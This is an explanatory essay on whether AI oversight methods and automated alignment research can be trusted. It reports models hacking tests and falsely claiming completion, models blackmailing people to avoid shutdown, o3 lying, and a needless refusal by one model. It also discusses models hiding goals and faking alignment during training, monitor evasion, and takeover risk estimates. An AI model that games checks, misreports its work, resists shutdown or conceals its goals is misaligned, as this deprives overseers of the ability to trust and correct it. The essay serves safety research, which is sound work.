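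But a perfect score on 100 known positions doesn't rule out faults in other positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a leading Go program, that uses a ring of connected stones. The attacker lets KataGo build the ring and then surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time to prevent the capture. The attack could work even when KataGo searched through ten million steps of play before each move. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned to do it without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

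Superhuman Go programs had existed for about six years by then. They had played enormous numbers of games against themselves, but a program that never attacks in this way gets no practice defending against it. The fault hardly affected results against ordinary opponents, so a developer who watched only those results would have had no reason to look for it.

The flaw was also hard to remove once it was found. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 program. The developers then trained on positions from that attack too, and another version won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, even when KataGo searched deeply. The training did help, since the new attacks won less often than the original had against an undefended program.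 But the superhuman program still misplayed positions that people find easy to play correctly.

These results suggest that Irving is too confident about capability failures. Developers notice weaknesses that lower a model's performance in normal use, but they can miss a weakness that appears only in unusual situations, even when they can score each game perfectly. This makes capability and alignment failures more alike than he says. Alignment failures are still just as worrying, because a dangerous one might also appear only in unusual situations. The researchers who attacked KataGo could train an opponent to look for flaws and use the rules of Go to confirm each success, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a research plan.

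### What a passing score is worth

Most oversight methods that pass a test may be unsound, even if most of them are good at what the test measures.

Suppose there are 100 possible methods, of which 30 are sound. A developer tests them all below human level. Of the sound methods, 80% pass, and the rest fail because they are hard to get working. Of the unsound methods, 60% pass, because their flaws do not matter until models are stronger. The developer then runs a second test on the methods that passed, designed to reproduce a known way that methods fail beyond human level. This time, 90% of the sound methods and 20% of the unsound ones pass.

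| | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Pass the first test | 24 | 42 | 36% |
| Pass both tests | 21.6 | 8.4 | 72% |

The first test eliminates a third of the methods, so it may look demanding. But a developer who picks one of the survivors at random is only slightly more likely to get a sound method than one who did no testing. What matters is how much more often sound methods pass than unsound ones:

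$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{pass rate of sound methods}}{\text{pass rate of unsound methods}}$$

Passing the first test multiplies the odds that a method is sound by 1.33, and passing the second multiplies them by 4.5. To be at least 95% sure of a method, a developer would need it to pass 14 independent tests like the first, or three like the second. But independent tests are hard to find, because a method that gives accurate verdicts on some exam questions will probably give accurate verdicts on others. If the same 66 methods pass every time, the share of them that are sound stays at 36%, however many tests the developer runs.

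Hill-climbing makes a good test less useful because developers keep changing a method until it passes. If this raises the share of unsound methods that pass the second test from 20% to 60%, the share of sound methods among those that pass falls from 72% to 46%.

A developer might also reject sound methods because they are too slow or expensive. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He thinks a company might accept one that is two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, but that this is hard in a race with competitors. If the developer rejects 12 of the 24 sound methods that passed the first test, but only six of the 42 unsound ones, just 25% of those left are sound, and it would have had a better chance of finding a sound method by picking at random from the original 100.

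Other figures would give a reassuring result. If 70 of the 100 methods were sound and only 10% of the unsound ones passed the first test, 95% of the methods that passed would be sound. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. To measure how often unsound methods pass, a developer would have to know already which methods are unsound, which is what the tests are meant to find out.

### Errors in the case for safety

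A developer who can't test soundness directly could still argue for it from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and studies of a model's internal workings. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents works out how to align the next. The agents also help estimate the probability that the next generation is *scheming*, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new generation, which then helps assess the one after it.

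Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents with no hidden objective could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. The developer would then deploy a misaligned model while believing that the work had succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues set aside two more obvious failures. The first agents might already be scheming and sabotage the research, or the research might fail to find a way to align the next generation, in which case the developer would know it had failed.

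People already make such mistakes in their own research, but AI agents' mistakes could be harder to catch. Training on human approval favours errors that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name and realise it is being tested. Reviewers might not think to check for this. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test from details that no reviewer would notice.

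Agents can also write papers much faster than people can read them, and reviewers under time pressure miss more mistakes. The safety of a superintelligent system might even depend on concepts that people do not have, in which case they could not follow the argument that the system is safe or find a mistake in it.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if every paper is correct, a developer can go wrong when combining them. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

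To put invented numbers on this, suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, having read the papers, the developer still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing either way. The probability of scheming is then

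$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.051$$

This is about 5%, roughly 50 times the first estimate. A hundred more papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 5% unless they also tested the theory.

A developer who notices a shared assumption like this one can allow for it, but some connections are hard to see. Papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them do. If you toss two fair coins and write down each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Comparing papers in pairs would not reveal a connection like that.

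Conclusions from different papers can also suddenly fail together. For example, many papers might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do so, all of their conclusions fail.

A developer could ask an agent to choose a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out, but would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Existing oversight methods do not solve this problem well either, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Standard debate, for instance, treats a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related estimates. Prover-estimator debate requires one model to state how its probabilities depend on one another, but this helps only if the model can give the right answer.

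The paper shows how a careful developer could be misled, but not how often this would happen. It reports no experiments, and because Irving is one of its authors, it isn't independent support for what he said in the interview. It also gives little attention to an advantage of automation. Agents could easily repeat a study under several different theories to show how much the conclusion depends on any one of them, though this would help only with assumptions that someone had thought to question.

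### Which research people can evaluate

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest, and that developers should automate that part first. He distinguishes three kinds of research, which apply to work on oversight as follows:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from work on oversight |
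|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score has improved | Raising the performance gap recovered |
| Normal science | They interpret experiments and test predictions | Finding out why debate helps some judges and not others |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Deciding whether a method would still work beyond human level |

People have a good record of evaluating normal science. Carlsmith attributes this to experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. Fields that have less of either tend to struggle. Economists, for example, often can't run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain. In conceptual research, people reach a view by thinking and arguing but never get to see the answer, and philosophers and political opponents can disagree for centuries.

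Conceptual research can later become empirical. Carlsmith counts the original proposals for debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as conceptual because nobody could properly test them at the time. Models are now good enough for experiments, and developers can improve some of these methods by hill-climbing on a score. But whether a high score today means that a method is sound will remain a conceptual question until there are superhuman models to test it on. Developers can therefore make rapid progress on the score without answering this question, which is the most important one.

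Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a textbook on string theory is accurate, you could check its contents or find out who wrote it and how. Researchers who read a colleague's paper usually do some of both, since they have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have much less evidence that an AI system was trying to get it right, and would then have to rely more on checking the work itself, which is hardest when the system is better than they are.

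Oversight methods might not help enough. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI models debate it. String theorists might have the same difficulty evaluating superhuman string theory.

He is optimistic because his goal is more modest. He wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and that work should be much easier to supervise than superhuman work. He thinks developers can probably build these systems without major conceptual advances. The systems could then run huge numbers of experiments, including tests of oversight methods that no person has thought of.

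But Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will also take conceptual work that people cannot check by experiment at the time. Even the case for trusting a human-level system is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine the evidence and decide what it means. He therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about which part is hardest, but expects more help from automated experiments than they do. Irving answers that agents can automate experiments on current models without automating the work of predicting when the results will stop applying.

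### If bad oversight also holds back capability

Irving's argument is weaker if the methods that fail to align models also tend to make them weak, as Reed suggested, because developers would then notice the problem.

Carlsmith argues that developers have strong commercial reasons to improve evaluation, because they also need it to automate capability research. For example, suppose a company asks an AI system for a plan to build a more advanced system, and the AI flatters the company by basing the plan on the company's mistaken ideas. The plan fails, and the company loses time and money.

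The 2024 experiment with hurried human judges also supports this, since models trained on the judges' approval got no better at the tasks.

If this objection is right, fewer of the unsound methods in the example with 100 methods would pass the first test. If 90% of the 70 unsound methods produced obviously weak models, only seven would pass, and 77% of the methods left would be sound. A wrong choice would be much less likely, but the seven unsound methods left would be those whose flaws did not affect capability.

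Irving still expects progress to continue, because a model that can do a month of difficult software engineering must already plan and reason well. Another reason to expect progress is that models don't learn only from the flawed judge. By working on proofs and programs, which software can check, a model can learn to plan and correct its mistakes. It can then use those skills on work where the judge rewards the wrong thing.

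During a training run meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader wanted. So bad oversight probably holds back capability on some tasks, and developers will catch some unsound methods as a result, but it would be surprising if they caught them all this way.

### Faults that developers can see

Reward hacking seems reassuring because developers can measure it and have strong reason to fix it, since customers complain when a coding assistant fakes its test results. In the recent study by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score on reward hacking benchmarks.

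Irving draws the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. He told 80,000 Hours that companies have tried very hard to remove reward hacking, but that the models they release still do plenty of it. He thinks this shows that developers don't understand the problem well enough to solve it by repeated correction, even when they can see it. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own figures from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of its attempts. These are extreme cases, because no honest attempt could succeed.

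The companies knew about this behaviour because they had tests for it, so the figures are not examples of hidden failure. A fall in the figures would be harder to interpret. Suppose a developer trains against every instance of cheating that a monitor finds, and the measured rate drops from 45% to 5%. The developer would see the same 5% whether the model had mostly stopped cheating or now cheated in ways the monitor doesn't recognise. Chen and colleagues say that their benchmarks are only a stand-in for misalignment in real use.

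It would help to know how many flaws safety researchers overlook. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving researchers faulty work, or a faulty model, without telling them, to see whether they noticed. The idea was that people who miss simple flaws are unlikely to find complicated ones. But its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, and reports no results.

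### Whether small failures come first

Developers might also get a series of small alignment failures before a large one. A model might delete some files or mislead a few customers long before it could threaten anyone's control over it. Developers could then correct the oversight method, as AlphaGo's team corrected its training. Irving accepts that this happens to some extent and says that developers do not have "exactly one shot".

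He doubts that small failures will be enough, because a model that causes only small problems may lack the ability to cause larger ones. If a model cheats when it can get away with it, he sees no strong reason to expect it to behave well once it can get away with much more.

Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, has suggested a reason for such a limit. In Reed's summary, developers will mostly train models on tasks that take a week, or at most a month, and the models will not learn to take over the world because that strategy cannot work in so little time. Irving calls this "a completely wrong argument" because a model could spend a week writing a plan that takes several years, then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week. He allows that we might be lucky and that models might prove unable to plan over long periods.

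Irving's reply shows that a model trained only on short tasks could have the skills for a long plan, but not that it would be motivated to carry one out. Shah's argument, as Reed describes it, is about what training rewards. If training never rewarded a model for taking over, the model would have to acquire that goal in some other way, perhaps by generalising from smaller kinds of cheating that were rewarded.

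If it happens that way, the smaller cheating would come first, and developers could notice it. They would have less warning from a model that avoided cheating only because it expected to be caught. Such a model could behave well in every small test and first cheat once it was strong enough that getting caught no longer mattered.

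## Whether roughly right supervision corrects itself

When each model supervises the next, a roughly right oversight method is good enough if the models correct most of the errors they inherit. But if they add to those errors, even a small flaw in the method can eventually ruin the result.

### A rule for inherited errors

Suppose each generation of models judges the next one's work during training. Call a model's error the share of cases in which it rewards the wrong behaviour. The simplest rule for how this share changes is

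$$e_{n+1} = r\,e_n + b$$

Here $e_n$ is the error of generation $n$, and $r$ is how much error a successor picks up for each unit of error in its supervisor. The constant $b$ is the new error that each generation adds, even under a perfect supervisor. If $r$ is below 1, supervision is error-correcting and the error settles at $b/(1-r)$. If $r$ is above 1, supervision is error-amplifying, and the error grows until nearly every verdict is wrong. With $b = 0.02$, the results are:

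| $r$ | Error at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% | 3.6% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 26% | 16.6% | 12.1% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 2% | 4.4% | 19.9% | 64.3% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 38% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |

When $r$ is 0.8, the starting error hardly matters in the long run. Later models improve on a poor first model but are worse than a very good one, so a developer who had worked for years to get the error down to 2% would lose most of that advantage. When $r$ is 1.2, a good start only delays the rise in error, which passes 50% in the ninth generation if it began at 2% and in the third if it began at 30%.

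Supervision that corrects its own errors can still be too inaccurate to use. With the same $b$, the error settles at 20% if $r$ is 0.9 and at 40% if $r$ is 0.95.

The weak-to-strong experiments give a rough idea of $r$. If a student always closes the same share of the gap between its teacher and its ceiling, then $r$ is 1 − PGR, and $b$ is the PGR times the ceiling's error. In the earlier example, the teacher's error was 40%, the ceiling's was 10%, and the PGR was 0.7. That makes $r$ 0.3 and $b$ 0.07, and the student's error is 0.3 × 40% + 7% = 19%. By this measure, the plain training that Burns and colleagues tried was error-correcting on most of their tasks. But on the task closest to real oversight, predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, the PGR was about 10%, so $r$ was about 0.9. In practice, $r$ may well be higher, because their students learned from fixed labels, while a model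 in reinforcement learning can search for answers that its judge wrongly approves.

The rule keeps $r$ fixed, which would be a mistake if supervision changes suddenly around human level. Suppose the error starts at 30%, and $r$ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 after the fifth generation. A developer who extrapolated from the first five generations would expect an error of 12% after ten, but the actual error would be 56%. The rule also counts all errors alike, although the next model can learn from consistent errors, such as rewarding flattery, but not from scattered ones.

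### Two stable end states

Under this rule, the starting error never decides where the process ends up. Irving thinks it might in real training. He told 80,000 Hours that there may be a good basin of attraction and an "evil" one. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to the same end state, much as all the rain that falls on one side of a ridge flows into the same river. A slightly more complicated rule, with invented numbers, behaves this way:

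$$e_{n+1} = e_n + e_n(1-e_n)(e_n - 0.4)$$

An error below 40% shrinks towards zero, and an error above 40% grows towards 100%.

| Error at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 33.9% | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| 45% | 46.2% | 55.2% | 81.8% |

After one generation, each error has moved by only about one percentage point. A test with 1,000 questions has a sampling error of about 1.6 points in this range, so a developer could not tell from it whether the error was rising or falling.

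Irving considers this one of the more hopeful cases, because a good enough start could lead to a good result. A model that is still good when it passes human level could steer its own training signal in the right direction, and its successors would get closer and closer to good behaviour. He thinks it is also possible that a training algorithm has no good end state, so that a model trained hard enough goes bad however good it was at the start.

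### How traits spread in training

Whether a small error grows depends partly on how far a trait spreads beyond the training data that produced it. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. In the best-known example, a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) lists emergent misalignment among the harms that became more visible that year.

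This can also happen by accident. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that models which learned to hack their rewards in real training environments became severely misaligned in other ways. A judge that wrongly approves one kind of cheating could therefore produce a model that is worse in many other respects, and that model might then judge the next. Hubinger says researchers have begun to find remedies, such as inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to think of itself as a cheat.

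Good traits may spread in a similar way, though the evidence in Hubinger's post is indirect because it comes from an experiment that spread bad habits. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about "reward model sycophants", AI systems with a long list of habits meant to please a reward model. They then trained it to show some of those habits, and it picked up the others without further training. Hubinger suggests teaching a model about all the good traits and then training only the ones that people can easily check, in the hope that it would acquire the rest. If this worked, it would make the good basin wider.

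Irving describes one case in which good training generalized too little and another in which it generalized too far. Sparrow was restrained in its factual answers but wrote racist poems. More recently, Claude Fable refused to answer an ordinary question about Irving's rental contract in Berkeley, apparently because it misclassified the request as some kind of cyberattack. These are single anecdotes, and a needless refusal is much less serious than a takeover, but they show that a developer can't assume a trait will apply exactly where people would expect.

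### Good behaviour and scale

Irving attributes to Amodei the view that good behaviour generalises with scale. In terms of the simple rule, this means that $r$ falls as models improve. Irving is recalling conversations from years ago, so Amodei may not think exactly this now. Irving also suspects a sort of "evaporative cooling", in which people who distrust generalisation leave the companies and those who remain are more optimistic.

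Some evidence supports the optimistic view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written specification. But it also reports that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes of greater capability.

Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, gives a more detailed account in *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026. He grew nervous early in 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were behaving badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked its test cases, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about his concerns, which he says "didn't age well". By the end of the year, newer models did much better in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour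 and another judges the resulting transcript. Anthropic dealt with blackmail and similar behaviour by adding some training examples, reinforcement learning tasks and reward model data. Leike says the rate of such behaviour has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Models can behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which could have inflated these results. Leike thinks the effect was fairly small. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, the model became both less aware and less misaligned.

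This is good evidence that developers can correct models, but much weaker evidence that models correct themselves. People found the bad dataset, chose the behaviours to fix and could read the transcripts. The extra data also targeted some of the behaviours that the audits measured. Redwood Research called current models "pretty misaligned" in an April 2026 post, but this conflicts with Leike's view less than it sounds, because the post is mostly about work that is hard to check.

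Leike also says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable. He sees this as the downside of simple fixes working so well. But if a little data can push a model either way, the good basin can't be very deep, at least when someone is deliberately pushing the model out of it.

### Leike's plan to stop at human level

Leike does not expect today's methods to carry over to superintelligence. Once people can no longer understand what models do, he writes, developers will in effect be hill-climbing on a test they cannot inspect and only partly trust. He reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, although its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of the year. The team's best guess is that its techniques add little because the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning.

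His optimism still comes from the smaller goal of building a trusted, roughly human-level alignment researcher, which can then work out how to align its successors. Researchers could read and check the model's work because it would be in their own field. If models turn out to be bad at choosing which ideas to pursue, developers can let them try many, keep the interesting results and replicate them in other runs.

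This plan limits how long errors can build up without human correction. If people check every generation up to human level, the chain of models that nobody can check starts from one they have good reason to trust. But a good start is enough only if later supervision corrects errors or the starting point is inside a good basin.

One reader of *Alignment is not solved* gave a reason to doubt that roughly right supervision would correct itself. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the research, they are likely to make the same subtle mistakes and miss them when checking one another. Replication by the same model wouldn't help much. The reader added that researchers use fuzzy judgement throughout the process, including when they decide what to plot and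 which patterns to mention, so nobody can check that judgement separately. This is a strong objection to relying on a single model. It would be weaker if developers used models from several companies, though many of those models learn from similar data.

### Hubinger's hidden goals

Hubinger agrees with Leike that current models are mostly well aligned and that developers should automate alignment research. He is more worried because he thinks the hardest problems have not appeared yet. When he wrote in November 2025, people could still understand what models did by reading transcripts, and every misaligned model they had found was easy to recognise. He doesn't think success with such models is much evidence that developers will succeed with models that are harder to understand.

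In early 2024 he had put a probability on each of three ways that training could end in catastrophe:

| Route to misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world creates an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and mostly not yet encountered |

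A persona is a character that a model plays. Hubinger thinks models now draw many of their misaligned personas from fiction about AI, which would explain their melodramatic blackmail. A weak model gains little from imitating a superintelligence because it imitates one badly. A much stronger model can do it well, so training would start to favour personas based on the model's prediction of how a real superintelligence behaves. A misaligned persona like this would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

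He worries most about training models on long tasks such as running a company. A model that does this well has to gather resources and influence, and enough training could turn it into an agent that consistently pursues long-term goals. Most such agents would want to keep those goals, so they would pretend to be aligned during training. Training that rewards only results would then not correct the goals, since the model would already be producing the rewarded results. In the simple rule, this amounts to an $r$ of 1 for the model's hidden goals, so each generation adds a little error and nothing removes it.

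A reader commenting on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* objected that hiding a goal uses some of a model's limited capacity for computation, so training should tend to redirect that capacity to doing the task better. This seems plausible when the model is short of capacity. If hiding the goal takes very little, training would only weakly favor removing that computation, and nobody has measured how much it takes in a model trained on long tasks.

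### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano helped to invent RLHF, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving one another.

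These odds are for each approach alone, so developers who combine several might do better. Suppose three approaches each have a 40% chance of working, and any one of them would be enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 78%. If they all fail for the same reason, such as a judge that can no longer recognise bad work, the chance is still 40%. Many approaches depend on models to judge other models, so the chance could easily be closer to 40% than to 78%.

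By Christiano's estimates, developers may also have little time. He told Patel that there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if companies go full speed ahead without precautions that would significantly slow them. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as seeing a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can.

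### Yudkowsky against Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years. He and Irving debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. They began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand higher the more he disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent systems, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

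Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a proof that some oversight method is sound would not refute it. A company would still have to choose that method, pay for it and implement it correctly. Irving is more hopeful about people's ability to coordinate. He told 80,000 Hours that developers should already have slowed down, and that slowing down would probably take the agreement of fewer than ten people, such as company heads and a few national leaders.

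Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, made the more general case in *The Problem* a year before the debate. They argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be wrong, and that the expected result of building one with anything like current methods is human extinction. On this view, it hardly matters whether roughly right supervision corrects itself, because current methods would not get developers close enough to a good end state. Irving thinks that a good basin may be within reach, but that developers don't yet know which methods lead to it.

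### Where they disagree on facts

Nobody in this dispute has tested a method on a superintelligent system, and Leike, Hubinger and Irving all describe superalignment as unsolved. Experiments could settle some of their factual disagreements before such a system exists.

One question is whether good behaviour spreads further as models become more capable, without people finding and fixing each fault. The view Irving attributes to Amodei is right only if it does. The improvement during 2025 fits that view, but we would also expect it if developers had just got better at fixing faults. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to leave a known fault unfixed and see whether the next generation of models had it too.

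Another is whether training on long tasks produces models that hide their goals. Leike had worried that more reinforcement learning would make models deceptive, and was reassured when developers controlled the problem in 2025. Hubinger looked at much the same models and was not reassured, because little of their training involved pursuing long-term goals in the real world. Hubinger's reading is better, because the evidence predates the kind of training he is worried about.

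They also disagree about how long models will stay near human level. Leike expects the change to an automated researcher to be gradual, which would let developers improve their safeguards as they go. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI went in a single year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. The change would probably be slower in alignment research, which nobody can score as perfectly as a program scores its own games of Go. But if Christiano is right that superintelligence could come within a year, developers may have only a generation or two of models to learn whether errors are shrinking. That would not be long enough to tell near the boundary between a good basin and a bad one.

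## Ways to test a method before relying on it

Researchers can't test an oversight method on a superintelligent system until someone builds one, so they need a substitute. Irving calls this "buying the future" and told 80,000 Hours about three ways to do it. One is to study the newest models, which is what AI companies mainly do. Researchers can also design a small experiment that reproduces one difficulty they expect once AI surpasses human level, or describe a superintelligent system mathematically and work out how a method would perform on it. The newest models are the most realistic substitute, but people can still supervise much of what they do, so the difficulties that worry Irving may not have appeared yet.

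### Proofs about simplified systems

With a mathematical model, researchers can prove that one method withstands a particular obstacle and another does not. The leading obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a protocol that withstands it:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true.
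2. Bob wins at once if he can show that the claim is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from how the subclaims combine.
3. The debate repeats on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, it will be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, Bob wins by pointing out that a single error would overturn it.

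With three levels like this, Bob has at least a one-in-64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. Over about 300 debates, he would have a 99% chance of catching it, while checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take about 970,000 judgements.

Bob can reject the earlier 1,000-step argument in the same way, without finding its error, because every step has to be true. Li and colleagues prove that on every individual question, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over many questions and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy. But fragile arguments fail under both protocols even when they are true, so the new protocol doesn't widen the range of questions debate can settle.

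Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that uses people only as a source of answers needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions to find the false subclaim, where $d$ is the number of levels and $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is (about 4 in the example). To do much better, researchers would have to assume more about how human judgements work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores a different kind of protocol, in which a single model proves its answer to a verifier, with no opponent.

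### Whether the proofs apply to real training

These proofs describe how debaters should play, but real models have to learn to play that way. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) therefore treat debate as a learning problem in which debaters have to infer the judge's unknown standards from verdicts. They prove that for some problems, debaters who oppose each other cannot learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

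They also find that errors by the judge can do a lot of damage. In ordinary learning of this type, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually settles near 1%. In some debate problems, a learner with a perfect judge makes only $d$ mistakes in total, but $k$ wrong verdicts force it to make a number proportional to $d \times k$. If $d$ is 10 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, the debaters might be wrong roughly 10% of the time, however long they train. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how often real tasks resemble them.

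Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, accepts much of this objection. It wants to prove that, under stated assumptions about training, a method leads to a tolerably low rate of unsafe behaviour given enough training and data. It does not try to prove that real neural networks will be safe, but it would bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, while admitting that they may never strictly hold. Such a proof is weak evidence that a method will work in practice. It is more useful for choosing between methods, because using one that fails even under generous assumptions would need a good justification.

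Researchers can check a simplified model by seeing whether it reproduces effects they have already observed. Irving would like a model that reduces training to two steps, in which a system first learns from human text, then repeatedly generates data and learns from that. A good version should show emergent misalignment and *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated data. For example, a model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers develops the same preference. If the simplified model reproduced both effects, researchers would have more reason to trust its predictions about oversight methods.

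Resolution can fund this attempt with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Of that, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to do no large training runs. Its research areas include complexity theory for oversight methods, learning theory, game theory and the study of personas. Irving also lists philosophy and agent foundations, which studies idealised decision-makers.

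He does not expect every area to succeed, but hopes a result in one will fill a gap in another. For example, complexity theorists might prove that debate is safe when both sides play perfectly, and learning theorists would then have to show that training can get models to play that way.

Irving also expects AI agents to speed up theory more than experiments, because software can check a proof. But software can't check whether the proof's definitions describe real training, so a company could end up with a correct proof that doesn't apply to how its AI is trained. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

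### Small experiments that reproduce an obstacle

Barnes's physics debates at OpenAI were an early experiment of this kind. People could argue at far greater length than the models of the time, so they ran into obfuscated arguments years before models were likely to.

Researchers could now build similar tests for models. They might write long arguments with planted flaws, keep the ones whose flaws the models cannot find, and train copies of one model, each with a different oversight method. Since the researchers know which arguments are flawed, they could see which methods reward flawed arguments. This would serve as the kind of second test that doubled the share of sound methods in the earlier example with 100 methods.

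Irving mentions a case in which experiments separated a harmful training method from a safer one. David Africa, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that training models to be consistent can accidentally make their written reasoning harder to follow. In a separate paper, researchers mostly fixed this problem with lighter training that matched only the statistics of how a model behaves in different modes. A developer who measured only consistency might have chosen the first method.

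He also suggests mapping how training can go right or wrong. Researchers would train a small model many times, changing the course of training at various points, and save perhaps 1,000 versions along the branching paths. Some paths would end in good behaviour and others in bad. Researchers could then look for early signs that a model was about to take a bad path, and test which methods kept it on a good one. This would let them study directly whether training has the good and bad basins that Irving describes, at least in a small model.

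All of these experiments rely on the small version of an obstacle behaving like the large one. They also cover only obstacles that somebody has thought of. Barnes was not looking for obfuscated arguments but found them because people were trying hard to win by any means, so it would make sense to include some open-ended attacks too.

### A safety case with missing evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Irving et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI research agent that a company trains with prover-estimator debate.

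The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, and after about 12 hours it returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Debate continues to judge the agent's actions while it works, and the company keeps training it on the results. The case rests on four claims:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
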